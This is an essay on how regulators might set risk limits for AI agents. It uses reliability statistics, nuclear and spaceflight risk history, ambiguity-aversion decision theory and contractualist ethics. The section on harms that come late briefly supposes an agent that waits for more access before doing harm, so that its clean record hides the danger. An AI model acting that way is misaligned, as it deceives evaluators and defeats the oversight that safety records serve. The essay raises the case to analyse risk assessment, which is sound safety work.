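A record without harm makes an agent look safer, but a first failure can be more useful if somebody acts on it. Bishop, a software reliability researcher at City University in London, argues that engineers can claim a higher level of safety for software if they fix it when failures appear, because this limits the expected number of accidents. In case A, a developer who runs 10,000 tasks one at a time and stops after the first serious harm reduces the expected number of harms from 10.1 to 0.19. If 1,000 copies run the same tasks at once, a dangerous agent could cause about 100 harms before anyone stops it.

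Staged release therefore has to limit the number of copies as well as the number of tasks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of a self-driving car's deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance that the next period will pass without a failure. Safe operation raises the estimate, which allows more cars on the road.

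### Harms that come late or only once

A record without harm is evidence against the hypothesis that a system is dangerous only if that hypothesis predicted harm by now. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system will cause one catastrophe within 60 months, and the first 24 months pass without one.

| When the catastrophe would happen | Remaining chance after 24 harmless months |
|---|---|
| On the first day | 0% |
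| In any of the 60 months, with equal probability | 3.1% |
| Only after month 36 | 5% |

In the last row, nobody could tell the safe system from the dangerous one by its record. An agent that waited for more access before doing harm would produce this same record. If the catastrophe were due in the fourth year, the risk for the coming year would even rise over time, from zero at the start to 5%.

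Ordinary tasks also provide little evidence about a harm that has only one opportunity to happen. An agent might handle a million routine changes to a power grid and then fail the first time it has to restart the whole grid after a blackout. None of those changes tested the restart, and the first real test might itself end in disaster. Assessors would need realistic simulations of the restart, or a safeguard that works even if the agent fails.

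### Per task, per year or per system

The total harm that a per-task limit allows grows with the number of tasks. At 1 serious harm per 10,000 tasks, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a year causes one every ten years on average, while an agent that does 10 million causes 1,000 a year. Aviation's limit per flight hour works the same way. The usual defence is that the benefits also grow with use, so if one task is worth its risk, 10 million are too. This is reasonable when the harms are separate and society can absorb them, but not when a shared flaw could cause them all at once.

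A yearly limit can cap the total, as long as regulators specify what it covers. The first draft of the American nuclear safety goals applied to each site, so two reactors on one site would have faced tighter requirements than two on separate sites. Some commenters objected. As NRC's *Regulatory Background on Multiunit Risk* explains, the Commission did not want a bias against shared sites, so it applied the goals to each reactor instead. As a result, nobody had a regulatory reason to estimate a site's total risk.

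Another American rule does take shared accidents into account. When planners decide how large an area to restrict around a site, they may consider each reactor separately if an accident in one would not start an accident in another. If the reactors are connected closely enough for one to endanger the others, planners must assume that they all release radioactive material at the same time. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to add together the risks from all copies unless they can show that the copies fail independently.

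*On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (2011) reports that NRC staff considered it reasonable to count risk per reactor, partly because no site had more than three reactors. That argument was weak even for nuclear power, since the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi had led to core damage in three reactors in March 2011. It is much weaker for an AI model that might run in a million copies.

A yearly limit also has to apply to each year, not to an average over the system's life. If a system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe on its first day and is otherwise safe, its risk averages 1% a year over five years. That average would meet a limit of 2% a year, although the risk in the first year is two and a half times the limit.

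A limit per system, covering every copy of a model for as long as it is in use, deals with both problems. Its weakness is that developers keep releasing new systems, and separate doubts about successive systems compound even though doubt about whether any one system is safe doesn't. If developers release 60 systems, each with an independent 5% chance of being catastrophic, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is again 95%. To keep the total at 5%, the limit for each system would have to be about 0.09%. If new systems inherit their predecessors' flaws, the doubts overlap and the total is lower, but the regulator would need evidence of how much they overlap before relaxing the limit.

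## Is harm from ignorance worse than an equal chance of harm?

Ignorance looks especially dangerous largely because of the pattern of harm it produces, since a shared flaw can make every copy of an agent fail at once. To judge ignorance by itself, we have to compare cases with the same pattern of harm. For example, two agents might each restart a region's power grid once. The random agent makes a random choice that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a blackout. The doubtful agent either has a flaw that is certain to cause the blackout or has no flaw, and the assessors put the probability of the flaw at 1 in 1,000. The blackout would do the same harm to the same people in both cases.

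The mean rule treats these agents alike. Someone who wants a stricter limit for the doubtful agent could argue that its 1 in 1,000 is only a guess, while testers have measured the random agent's rate. They could also argue that if the flaw exists, the people in the region never had a chance of escaping. Decision theorists have mostly debated the first argument, and moral philosophers the second.

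### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described choices in which many reasonable people do not want to follow the standard theory of rational choice. In the best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. In the version on Econport, an economics teaching site, a winning bet pays $100.

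| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Both times they pick the bet with a known probability of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow. But no single probability of black fits both choices. The first choice implies that black has a probability below 1/3, while the second implies that red or yellow has a probability below 2/3, which puts black above 1/3.

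The choices violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an event should not affect the choice between two options that give the same result when it happens. A yellow ball pays nothing on either of the top two bets and $100 on either of the bottom two. Without the yellow column, the bottom two rows are identical to the top two, so anyone who prefers red should also prefer red or yellow.

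Ellsberg thought people made these choices in a "deliberate and orderly" way, not by mistake, and a simple rule describes the choices even though no assignment of probabilities does. Still, a bettor who dislikes the unknown proportion can avoid depending on it by tossing a fair coin to choose between black and yellow. This wins with probability exactly 1/3, the same as red, however many black balls there are. A regulator deciding about one agent usually can't hedge this way, because there is no opposite bet to randomise with.

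### From the mean to the worst case

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal rule that fits these choices. The chooser starts with a set of probability distributions, works out each option's expected utility under every one of them, and judges the option by the lowest result:

value of an option = lowest value, over all q in the set, of E_q[utility]

They then pick the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, which is why the rule is called maximin. The probability of drawing black from the urn can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected winnings are $33 for red and $0 for black, so a maximin chooser picks red. They are $67 for black or yellow and $33 for red or yellow, so the same chooser picks black or yellow. Both are the common choices. When the outcomes are harms, the lowest expected utility is the highest expected harm, and maximin becomes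 the worst-credible-model rule.

A regulator may want something between the mean and the worst case. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a model that allows this. The chooser prefers the option with the higher value of

E_μ[φ(E_π[utility])]

Here π is one possible model, and the inner average covers chance within it. The function φ (phi) transforms that average. The outer average covers ignorance about which model is right, using the weights μ (mu) that the chooser gives the models. If φ is a straight line, the result is the ordinary mean. If φ flattens out as utility rises, a model with below-average utility lowers the value by more than a model equally far above average raises it, so the chooser is averse to ignorance.

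For failure rates, a simple version raises each possible rate to a power k, averages the results and takes the k-th root:

adjusted rate = (w₁f₁ᵏ + w₂f₂ᵏ + …)^(1/k)

The American nuclear committee similarly raised death tolls to the power of 1.2, which penalised larger accidents, but the exponent here penalises ignorance about the failure rate. The table compares the agent in case B with an agent known to fail at the same mean rate.

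| k | Adjusted rate, case B | Adjusted rate, known agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean rule) | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |
| 1.2 | 0.00022 | 0.00011 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.00011 |
| 10 | 0.0063 | 0.00011 |
| Without limit (worst case) | 0.01 | 0.00011 |

With k at 2, a regulator would treat the agent in case B like one known to fail on 1 task in 1,000. An agent starting from case A would need to complete about 700 test tasks without causing harm to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, compared with 250 under the mean rule.

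Klibanoff and colleagues consider it a key advantage that their model separates how much ignorance there is from how much the chooser minds it. A regulator could then ask experts for the weights and let elected officials choose k. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, uses thought experiments like Ellsberg's to dispute this separation. The objection probably matters less for a written limit, which can state the weights and the exponent, than for an economist trying to infer both from people's choices. But the model does not determine what k should be, and bets on coloured balls are a weak guide to how strictly to regulate a power grid.

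Any k above 1 also restores the developer's incentive to relabel ignorance as chance. If the flaw in the doubtful agent counts as ignorance, the agent's possible failure rates are 0 and 1, and with k at 2 its adjusted rate is the square root of 0.001, or about 3%. If the developer persuades the regulator to count the flaw as chance, the adjusted rate drops to 0.1%.

### Turning down free information

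Al-Najjar and Weinstein object in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational also means accepting behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information.

The urn shows how this can happen. Suppose a maximin chooser has bet on black or yellow. A friend who has seen the ball offers to say whether it is yellow, after which the chooser may switch to red or yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the probability of black is anywhere from 0 to 2/3 and the probability of red is at least 1/3, so the chooser switches. Either way, once they have heard the answer, the chooser considers their final bet at least as good as the original. But planning to switch if the ball is not yellow is equivalent to betting on red or yellow from the start, which lowers the minimum expected value from $67 to $33. A chooser who foresees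 this would pay up to $33 not to hear the answer.

The chooser could avoid the trap by promising to keep the original bet. But then they would keep black after hearing that the ball is not yellow, while someone who was offered only red or black from the start would take red. The two people face the same balls and prizes, and differ only in what a yellow ball would have paid, which is no longer possible. Al-Najjar and Weinstein list a similar fault, sensitivity to sunk costs.

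Another, more technical solution is to choose a set of probabilities that cannot produce a reversal. In the urn, the chooser would let the probability of yellow vary independently of how the rest divides between red and black. The lowest expected value of black or yellow then falls to $0, so the chooser prefers red or yellow both before and after the friend speaks. But this solution has two serious drawbacks. The enlarged set allows the probability of red to be anything from 1/9 to 1, although everyone knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red, and the chooser no longer makes the choices that the theory was meant to explain.

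*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, argues that many of their main objections do not apply to quite a few newer models. It also considers Ellsberg's examples a poor setting for understanding why a reasonable person might want to be cautious about ignorance.

In the urn, a milder aversion makes the problem smaller. Suppose a chooser uses the smooth model with a square root for φ and gives equal weight to 0, 30 and 60 black balls. This chooser also makes both common choices and, if they update their weights by Bayes' theorem, switches after hearing that the ball is not yellow. But they value the original bet at $67 and the plan of switching at $64, so they would pay only about $3 to avoid the information.

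A regulator can stop anyone from refusing a test by making tests compulsory. But if the regulator is averse to ignorance, it may still reject after a test what it would have approved without one, as in the earlier example of dilation with an inspection of unknown accuracy. This is a real drawback of aversion to ignorance, though a regulator could reasonably accept a little of it in return for more protection against badly founded estimates.

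### Refusing a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues against the view that it can be unreasonable to assign a precise probability when evidence is limited. Levi and Walley hold that view, and another defender calls the demand for precise probabilities "the sin of false precision".

Elga's argument uses two bets like the earlier ones on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The bets are offered one after the other, and the person knows in advance that both are coming. Someone with a single probability of heads should take the first bet if that probability is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4, so they always take at least one. A maximin chooser whose probabilities of heads range from 10% to 90% finds that each bet has a lowest expected value of −$7.50,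 and turns both down. They miss a certain $5 gain from taking both. If they also owe someone $5, they are left with a sure loss that the two bets would have cancelled.

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the maximin rule against this objection. The rule does lead to the $5 if the chooser looks ahead and evaluates their bets together. Once they have the first bet, refusing the second leaves them with a lowest expected value of −$7.50, and accepting it guarantees $5, so they would accept. Knowing this, they see the first bet as a choice between a guaranteed $5 and nothing, and take it. It is reasonable for the first bet to influence the decision about the second, because the first is still in force and the second insures it.

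The defence works only if the chooser knows that the second bet is coming, and a regulator may not know which AI systems developers will submit next year. Elga's alternative has a drawback too, because it requires assessors to give a number even when they would have to make it up. So the argument seems to support judging related systems together more than it supports adopting the mean rule.

### Whose evidence sets the size of a complaint

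Bettors risk their own money, but a developer who releases an AI agent imposes risk on other people, who can ask for a justification. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is permissible only if no one could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. On a natural reading, this means comparing the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option, without adding up different people's complaints. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free the worker only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon holds that they should do so, however many people are watching.

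Contractualists disagree about how to treat people who face only a risk of harm. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before the outcome, and discount a complaint about death in proportion to how unlikely the death is. They could use either the objective chance of death or its probability on the evidence of whoever imposes the risk, and which one they should use matters a great deal in a series of cases that Otsuka (2015) introduced in *Risking life and limb*.

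*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells and extends the series. A comet carries a germ that will kill millions unless the government acts. One way of stopping it will cause a man in Florida to lose a leg. The other releases dust over California that will kill exactly one of its 40 million people, the one with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is. In a second version, an indeterministic roulette wheel in the sky picks the victim. In a third, 40 million guns are each aimed at a different Californian, and each has an independent 1 in 40 million chance of firing.

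Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges risk by the available evidence. As Steuwer reports the view, if finding out who will die is impossible or too burdensome, the imposer faces many small complaints and no large one. No Californian's complaint about a 1 in 40 million risk can then outweigh the loss of a leg. Steuwer replies that the person with the predisposition faces certain death even if nobody knows who they are, so their complaint counts in full. Under the roulette wheel, no particular person is certain to die before the spin, and Steuwer would allow the risk. Otsuka would spare the Californians in both cases, because somebody is certain to die. Otsuka's position is close to the ex post view, on which whoever turns out to be the victim has a complaint.

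Steuwer mainly argues that contractualism asks whether an act could be justified to someone, not whether anybody can deliver the justification. Adding a name and date of birth to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" therefore adds nothing morally important. In another of Steuwer's examples, a doctor has to give two unconscious patients the same treatment. They have different diseases, so the treatment will help one and harm the other, but the doctor doesn't know which patient has which disease. The patients' interests conflict, even though they seem not to because both have the same prospects on the evidence, and a doctor who overlooked the conflict would be deceiving themselves.

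Steuwer also thinks it is worse to doom someone than to expose them to bad luck, since an unlucky victim at least could have escaped. The example is a possibly untrue story about an air base in the Second World War where only one pilot in four survived a tour of missions. Under a rejected plan, half the pilots would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have flown at all. In Steuwer's version, nobody knows which planes carry the bombs, so on the evidence every pilot who boards has a 50% risk of death, instead of the 75% risk from a normal tour. Steuwer still thinks the plan is wrong because it dooms half the pilots.

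Rejecting the plan to avoid doom leads to 25 more deaths per 100 pilots, since the usual missions kill 75 and the plan kills 50. Before knowing their own fate, each pilot would have a strong reason to prefer the plan. Steuwer considers whether people are repelled because the commanders would be killing their own pilots, and answers that the plan would be no better if a saboteur had removed the fuel and the commanders merely failed to call the planes back. Even so, the intuition against the plan seems too weak to support a safety limit that would allow more deaths.

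A different objection is that objective chance may not exist at the scale of coins and people. In *Determinism and the Value and Fairness of Equal Chances*, Otsuka (2017) argues that a fair coin's probability of 0.5 reflects only our ignorance, because the laws of physics almost certainly determine how it will land. If so, every accident victim was certain to be harmed, and Steuwer's view would forbid air travel and construction work along with the dust. In a later talk, *Determinism and the value and fairness of lotteries* (2023), Otsuka holds that a lottery makes things fairer even if its chances exist only relative to what people know.

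Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level of description. A slightly harder toss might turn heads into tails, but no person can choose to toss a coin with a force of exactly 0.18345 newtons. At the level of what people can do, the result of a toss is open until the coin lands. Once it has landed under someone's hand, the only uncertainty left is ignorance. This answer preserves the distinction between chance and ignorance but makes it depend on the choice of model, as engineers have found with the labels "aleatory" and "epistemic".

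Critics of both ex ante views prefer an ex post view, which looks at outcomes. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that discounting each person's complaint in advance has implications that most contractualists would find very hard to accept. But the ex post view has a problem with scale. Suppose a chemical would save every Californian from losing a finger but give each of them an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death. The chance that it kills somebody is 63% in the whole state and about 1% in Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 residents. Steuwer points out that the ex post view could forbid the state to use the chemical but allow every county to use it, even though the effect on each person would be the same.

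### A risk that everyone shares

All these cases involve separate victims, whereas a failed power grid or a worse catastrophe would harm everyone at once. Steuwer describes one case like this. A gas that stops the comet has a 1 in 40 million objective chance of turning toxic, and if it does, all 40 million Californians die. The expected number of deaths is one, as with the dust, the wheel and the guns.

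The missing case is a shared risk that comes from ignorance. Suppose the gas turns toxic only if the soil contains a certain mineral. The mineral is either there or not, and on the best evidence, the probability that it is there is 1 in 40 million. The table shows the probability of death on which the strongest complaint in California is based.

| Threat | On the imposer's evidence | By objective chance | Ex post |
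|---|---|---|---|
| Dust and a genetic predisposition | 1 in 40 million | certain | certain |
| Roulette wheel | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | certain |
| Independent guns | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 63% |
| Gas, random reaction | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million |
| Gas, unknown mineral | 1 in 40 million | zero or certain | 1 in 40 million |

The objective view is hard to apply to the mineral case. The government knows that somebody is doomed by the dust and just doesn't know who, but the mineral dooms either everyone or no one, and no description of the victims reveals which. The government can't act on a chance it doesn't know, so it has to reduce the complaint by its own uncertainty. That gives 1 in 40 million, the same as for the random reaction.

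A defender of the objective view could still argue that the mineral's victims would be doomed, not merely unlucky. But much of the case for that distinction comes from fairness between people. John Broome, whom Steuwer cites, argues that the loser of a lottery has a stronger complaint if they could never have won. This makes sense when somebody else got the prize, but when everyone shares the same fate, nobody has been passed over. People outside California might benefit without sharing the risk, and that may well be unfair, but it is equally unfair whether the gas reacts by chance or because of a mineral.

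Suppose a company must install one of two sealed agents, exactly one of which will black out the whole region. If the company takes the agent on the left, the outcome is already settled but unknown. If it tosses a coin to choose, the blackout has a true chance of 1/2. Someone who thinks a risk is worse when its outcome is already settled should want the toss and be willing to pay a little for it. But the toss doesn't seem to benefit the residents if they have good reason to think the two agents are equally likely to be faulty. If they suspect that somebody put the faulty agent on the left, the toss is valuable because it guarantees a probability that was only a guess before. So when everyone shares the risk, a poor basis for the probability can be a reason for caution, but the fact that the outcome is already settled doesn't seem to be one.

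The gas example also shows a weakness in all the views that don't add up complaints. A 1 in 40 million risk is trivial to each person, so these views imply that the government should save one man's leg and accept a small chance of killing everyone in an entire state. With the nuclear committee's exponent of 1.2, that gamble counts as much as about 33 expected deaths in separate accidents. Steuwer accepts that enough expected deaths can override individual complaints, much as the threat of a catastrophe can override a right. Francis argues that preventing a small risk of serious harm to very many people can matter more than preventing the same harm to a few who are certain to suffer it. Contractualism needs some correction of this kind before anyone uses it to set a limit on catastrophes.

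### The limits that follow

Maximising expected value supports the mean rule, under which the random agent and the doubtful agent face the same limit. Maximin supports the worst-credible-model rule, and the smooth model supports a limit on the adjusted rate. Maximin and the smooth model need not be stricter about every kind of ignorance. If a warehouse holds 1,000 copies of the agent, exactly one has the flaw and a worker picks a copy at random, the 1 in 1,000 probability of a flaw is as well founded as the probability of drawing a red ball, so a regulator can treat it like chance. If the assessors can say only that the probability of a flaw is between zero and 1 in 100, maximin counts it as 1 in 100.

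Frick's view leads to a limit on each person's risk, given the evidence. On this view, ignorance is an excuse only when finding out is impossible or too burdensome, so the evidence naturally includes what the developer could reasonably have obtained. A developer who skips an easy inspection for the flaw could not rely on the 1 in 1,000 figure.

On Steuwer's view, a risk limit would have to apply to the worst-affected group, even if neither the developer nor the users know who belongs to it. Suppose a medical agent gives dangerous advice to 1 user in a million. If the errors are random, every user has the same small risk, but if the agent always fails for people with a certain rare allergy, those users are certain to get dangerous advice. An average over all users doesn't show this difference. Applying the limit to the worst-affected group seems right even if we reject the rest of Steuwer's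 view, because a developer who knows that such a group exists can look for it and warn people.

The ex post view limits the chance that anyone suffers serious harm. As with the fleet of 1,000 copies, this limit is more lenient towards a shared flaw than towards independent failures. A regulator who adopted it because they especially feared ignorance would end up treating ignorance more leniently than chance.

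## How wrong past risk estimates were

Whatever weight a regulator gives to ignorance, someone has to estimate how much of it there is. The people who assessed the risk usually do this, and they may misjudge how wrong they could be. Nuclear power and spaceflight have decades of risk estimates that we can compare with the accidents that followed.

### The 1975 reactor study

Early estimates of reactor risk were mostly opinion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, experts polled in 1957 put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) recounts that General Electric calculated the same figure in 1966. The company assumed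 that a catastrophe required three subsystems to fail and that each would fail once in a hundred years.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was far more thorough. Sixty people, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent three years tracing thousands of ways an accident could unfold. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, and that their accident probabilities could be five times too high or too low, which gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. They conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

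The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed the method but found the error bounds "greatly understated". The group could not tell whether the estimate itself was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made the result pessimistic, but had also dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which made it optimistic. The group was sure that an error factor of five was too small but couldn't say what the right factor was. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

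One calculation in the study shows how the team left its ignorance out of the result. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would fail together. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, they fail together once in a million. The team didn't know how closely the failures were linked, so it multiplied these last two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two figures is about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher.

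The width of the error range matters even if the central estimate is right. The study reported medians and generally assumed lognormal distributions. In such a distribution, if the median is 1 in 20,000 and the 95th percentile is five times higher, the mean is about 1 in 12,400. If the 95th percentile should have been 20 times the median, the mean is about 1 in 3,800. The NRC later adopted a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a plant's total core damage frequency. The first mean is within that limit and the second exceeds it, although the median is within it in both cases.

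### Predicted and observed core damage

Six months after the Lewis review, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted. The accident combined an ordinary disturbance, a small coolant leak and operator mistakes. Rasmussen's team had identified all three as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The team's ranking of dangers was therefore useful whether or not its estimate of the total risk was right.

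Checking the total is harder because the observed rate depends on which accidents and reactors an analyst counts. The table combines Raju's counts with others the NRC has collected.

| What the analyst counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima, worldwide | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
| All reactors ever connected to a grid, including experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
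| Commercial reactors with significant melting of fuel | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| American light-water reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

The last row is the fairest test of the 1975 study, which covered only American reactors of this kind. The observed rate is about five times the estimate, at the edge of the stated range. But one accident is weak evidence, because if the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 were correct, there would be a 17% chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years. NRC staff calculate that the American record is compatible with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250.

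The record does count against those who thought the study too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, which would make the true rate about 1 in 150,000. At that rate, the chance of even one American accident would have been under 3%. The company did agree with the Lewis group that the study's error bars were too small, and it put the factor at 13.

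Six accidents in 15,247 reactor-years worldwide is about eight times the rate that Rasmussen's study estimated for American plants. The NRC objects to such comparisons because they treat all reactors as interchangeable. Estimates for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and operators have changed their plants after each major accident. The agency considers global rates too coarse for regulatory decisions, but accepts that analysts should re-examine their models when those rates differ greatly from the PRAs. Its own survey of 61 American reactors found calculated frequencies from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of 1 in 20,000, the same as Rasmussen's figure.

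This is a good objection to using the global rate for a particular reactor today, but a weaker reason to trust a first estimate for a new technology. The improvements that followed Three Mile Island and Fukushima made later reactors safer, but they also corrected faults that earlier assessors had missed or underestimated. An AI developer assessing a new kind of agent is in the same position as those earlier assessors.

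Raju most sharply criticizes the estimates for newer designs. Areva calculated a core damage frequency of about 7 in 10 million per reactor-year for one of its reactors, and Indian officials gave 1 in 10 million for a Russian design. In a simple model that treats all reactors alike and counts Fukushima as one accident, the probability that the true rate is as low as 1 in 10 million is about 4 in a trillion trillion. Raju finds such figures implausible even after allowing for large improvements in safety over time. The accidents happened in older designs, though, so they are stronger evidence against the method's very low estimates than against the safety of any one reactor. Experience could not confirm a rate of 1 in 10 million either, because a fleet of 400 reactors would be expected to have only one accident every 25,000 years.

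Fukushima also shows how such low numbers arise. The tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju supposes that each generator has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of 12 failing together would be around 1 in 100 billion.

### Two losses in 135 flights

Before Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, described the disagreement in an appendix to its report.

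NASA lost Challenger on the programme's 25th flight. It lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and ended the programme in 2011 after 135 flights. The chance of losing two or more Shuttles in that many flights was about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39% by the engineers'.

But the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. NASA's last probabilistic risk assessments put the risk at about 1 in 90 per flight. When its analysts applied the same methods to the Shuttle as it was in the early 1980s, they got about 1 in 10. At that rate, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the 1 in 10 estimate is somewhat high. If the estimate is right, the engineers underestimated the early risk tenfold and the managers underestimated it 10,000-fold.

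Much of the risk missing from past estimates came from dangers that people knew about but underrated. Engineers had already seen damage to the rubber seals that failed on Challenger, and NASA knew that foam from the fuel tank could strike the Shuttle, as it did on Columbia's last flight.

NASA analysts later proposed an allowance for such "unknown and underappreciated" risks. They compared what assessors of earlier systems had calculated with what experience eventually showed, and used the difference to estimate how much risk a new assessment would probably miss. The designer then has to satisfy

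calculated risk + allowance ≤ limit

The allowance is larger for a complex new system developed under time pressure, and it shrinks as successful operation and repairs accumulate. It makes the limit account for completeness uncertainty without requiring anyone to name the accidents missing from the estimate.

NASA limited the chance of losing the crew to 1 in 270 for missions of up to 210 days on the commercial capsules that carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Before SpaceX's Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020, its calculated risk was 1 in 276, about 2% below the limit. If the allowance had been as large as the calculated risk, the calculated risk would have had to be 1 in 540 or lower to meet the limit.

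### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a calculated risk is really the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The argument might be flawed, so the total risk is

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a report calculates a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, and a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw. If it does, the reader still considers a catastrophe unlikely and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The total is then

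0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001001

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. With the same two assumptions about flaws, a more impressive calculation hardly helps.

| Calculated risk | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 2 in 1 million |
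| 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | about 1 in 1 million |

An extreme example comes from the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had published no figure for this risk, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. The chance of an error in the physics is far larger, so the figure is little help in estimating the total risk.

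Serious errors are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. If an argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in its background theory, a 1 in 100 chance in its model of the particular case and a 1 in 1,000 chance in its arithmetic, it has about a 1.1% chance of being flawed.

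Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in an argument might just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated, but a calculated risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion. A second, independent argument helps. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. This calculation requires the arguments to be independent, which is unlikely if both rely on the same tests.

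The formula's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, because there is rarely any evidence for it. Changing that estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the total risk to 1 in 10,000, while changing it to one in a million lowers the total to 2 in a billion. The formula shows that a single argument is not enough to make an estimate of one in a billion credible, but it can't provide a reliable estimate to replace it.

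### Forecasts of catastrophe from AI

Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no data comparable to the valve and engine tests that reactor and Shuttle analysts could run. The sceptical and concerned groups that Lohn compared put the probability at 0.001 and 0.25, a 250-fold difference. Averaging the two estimates gives about 0.13, while taking the square root of their product, the method that the Lewis group ridiculed, gives about 0.016.

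Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Astronomers can use physics and records of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, but no theory does the same for AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgement. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the median among experienced forecasters was 0.38%. Participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

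A forecaster can have an excellent track record and still greatly exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but raises anything below 1% to 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores higher. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them more than a guess as justification.

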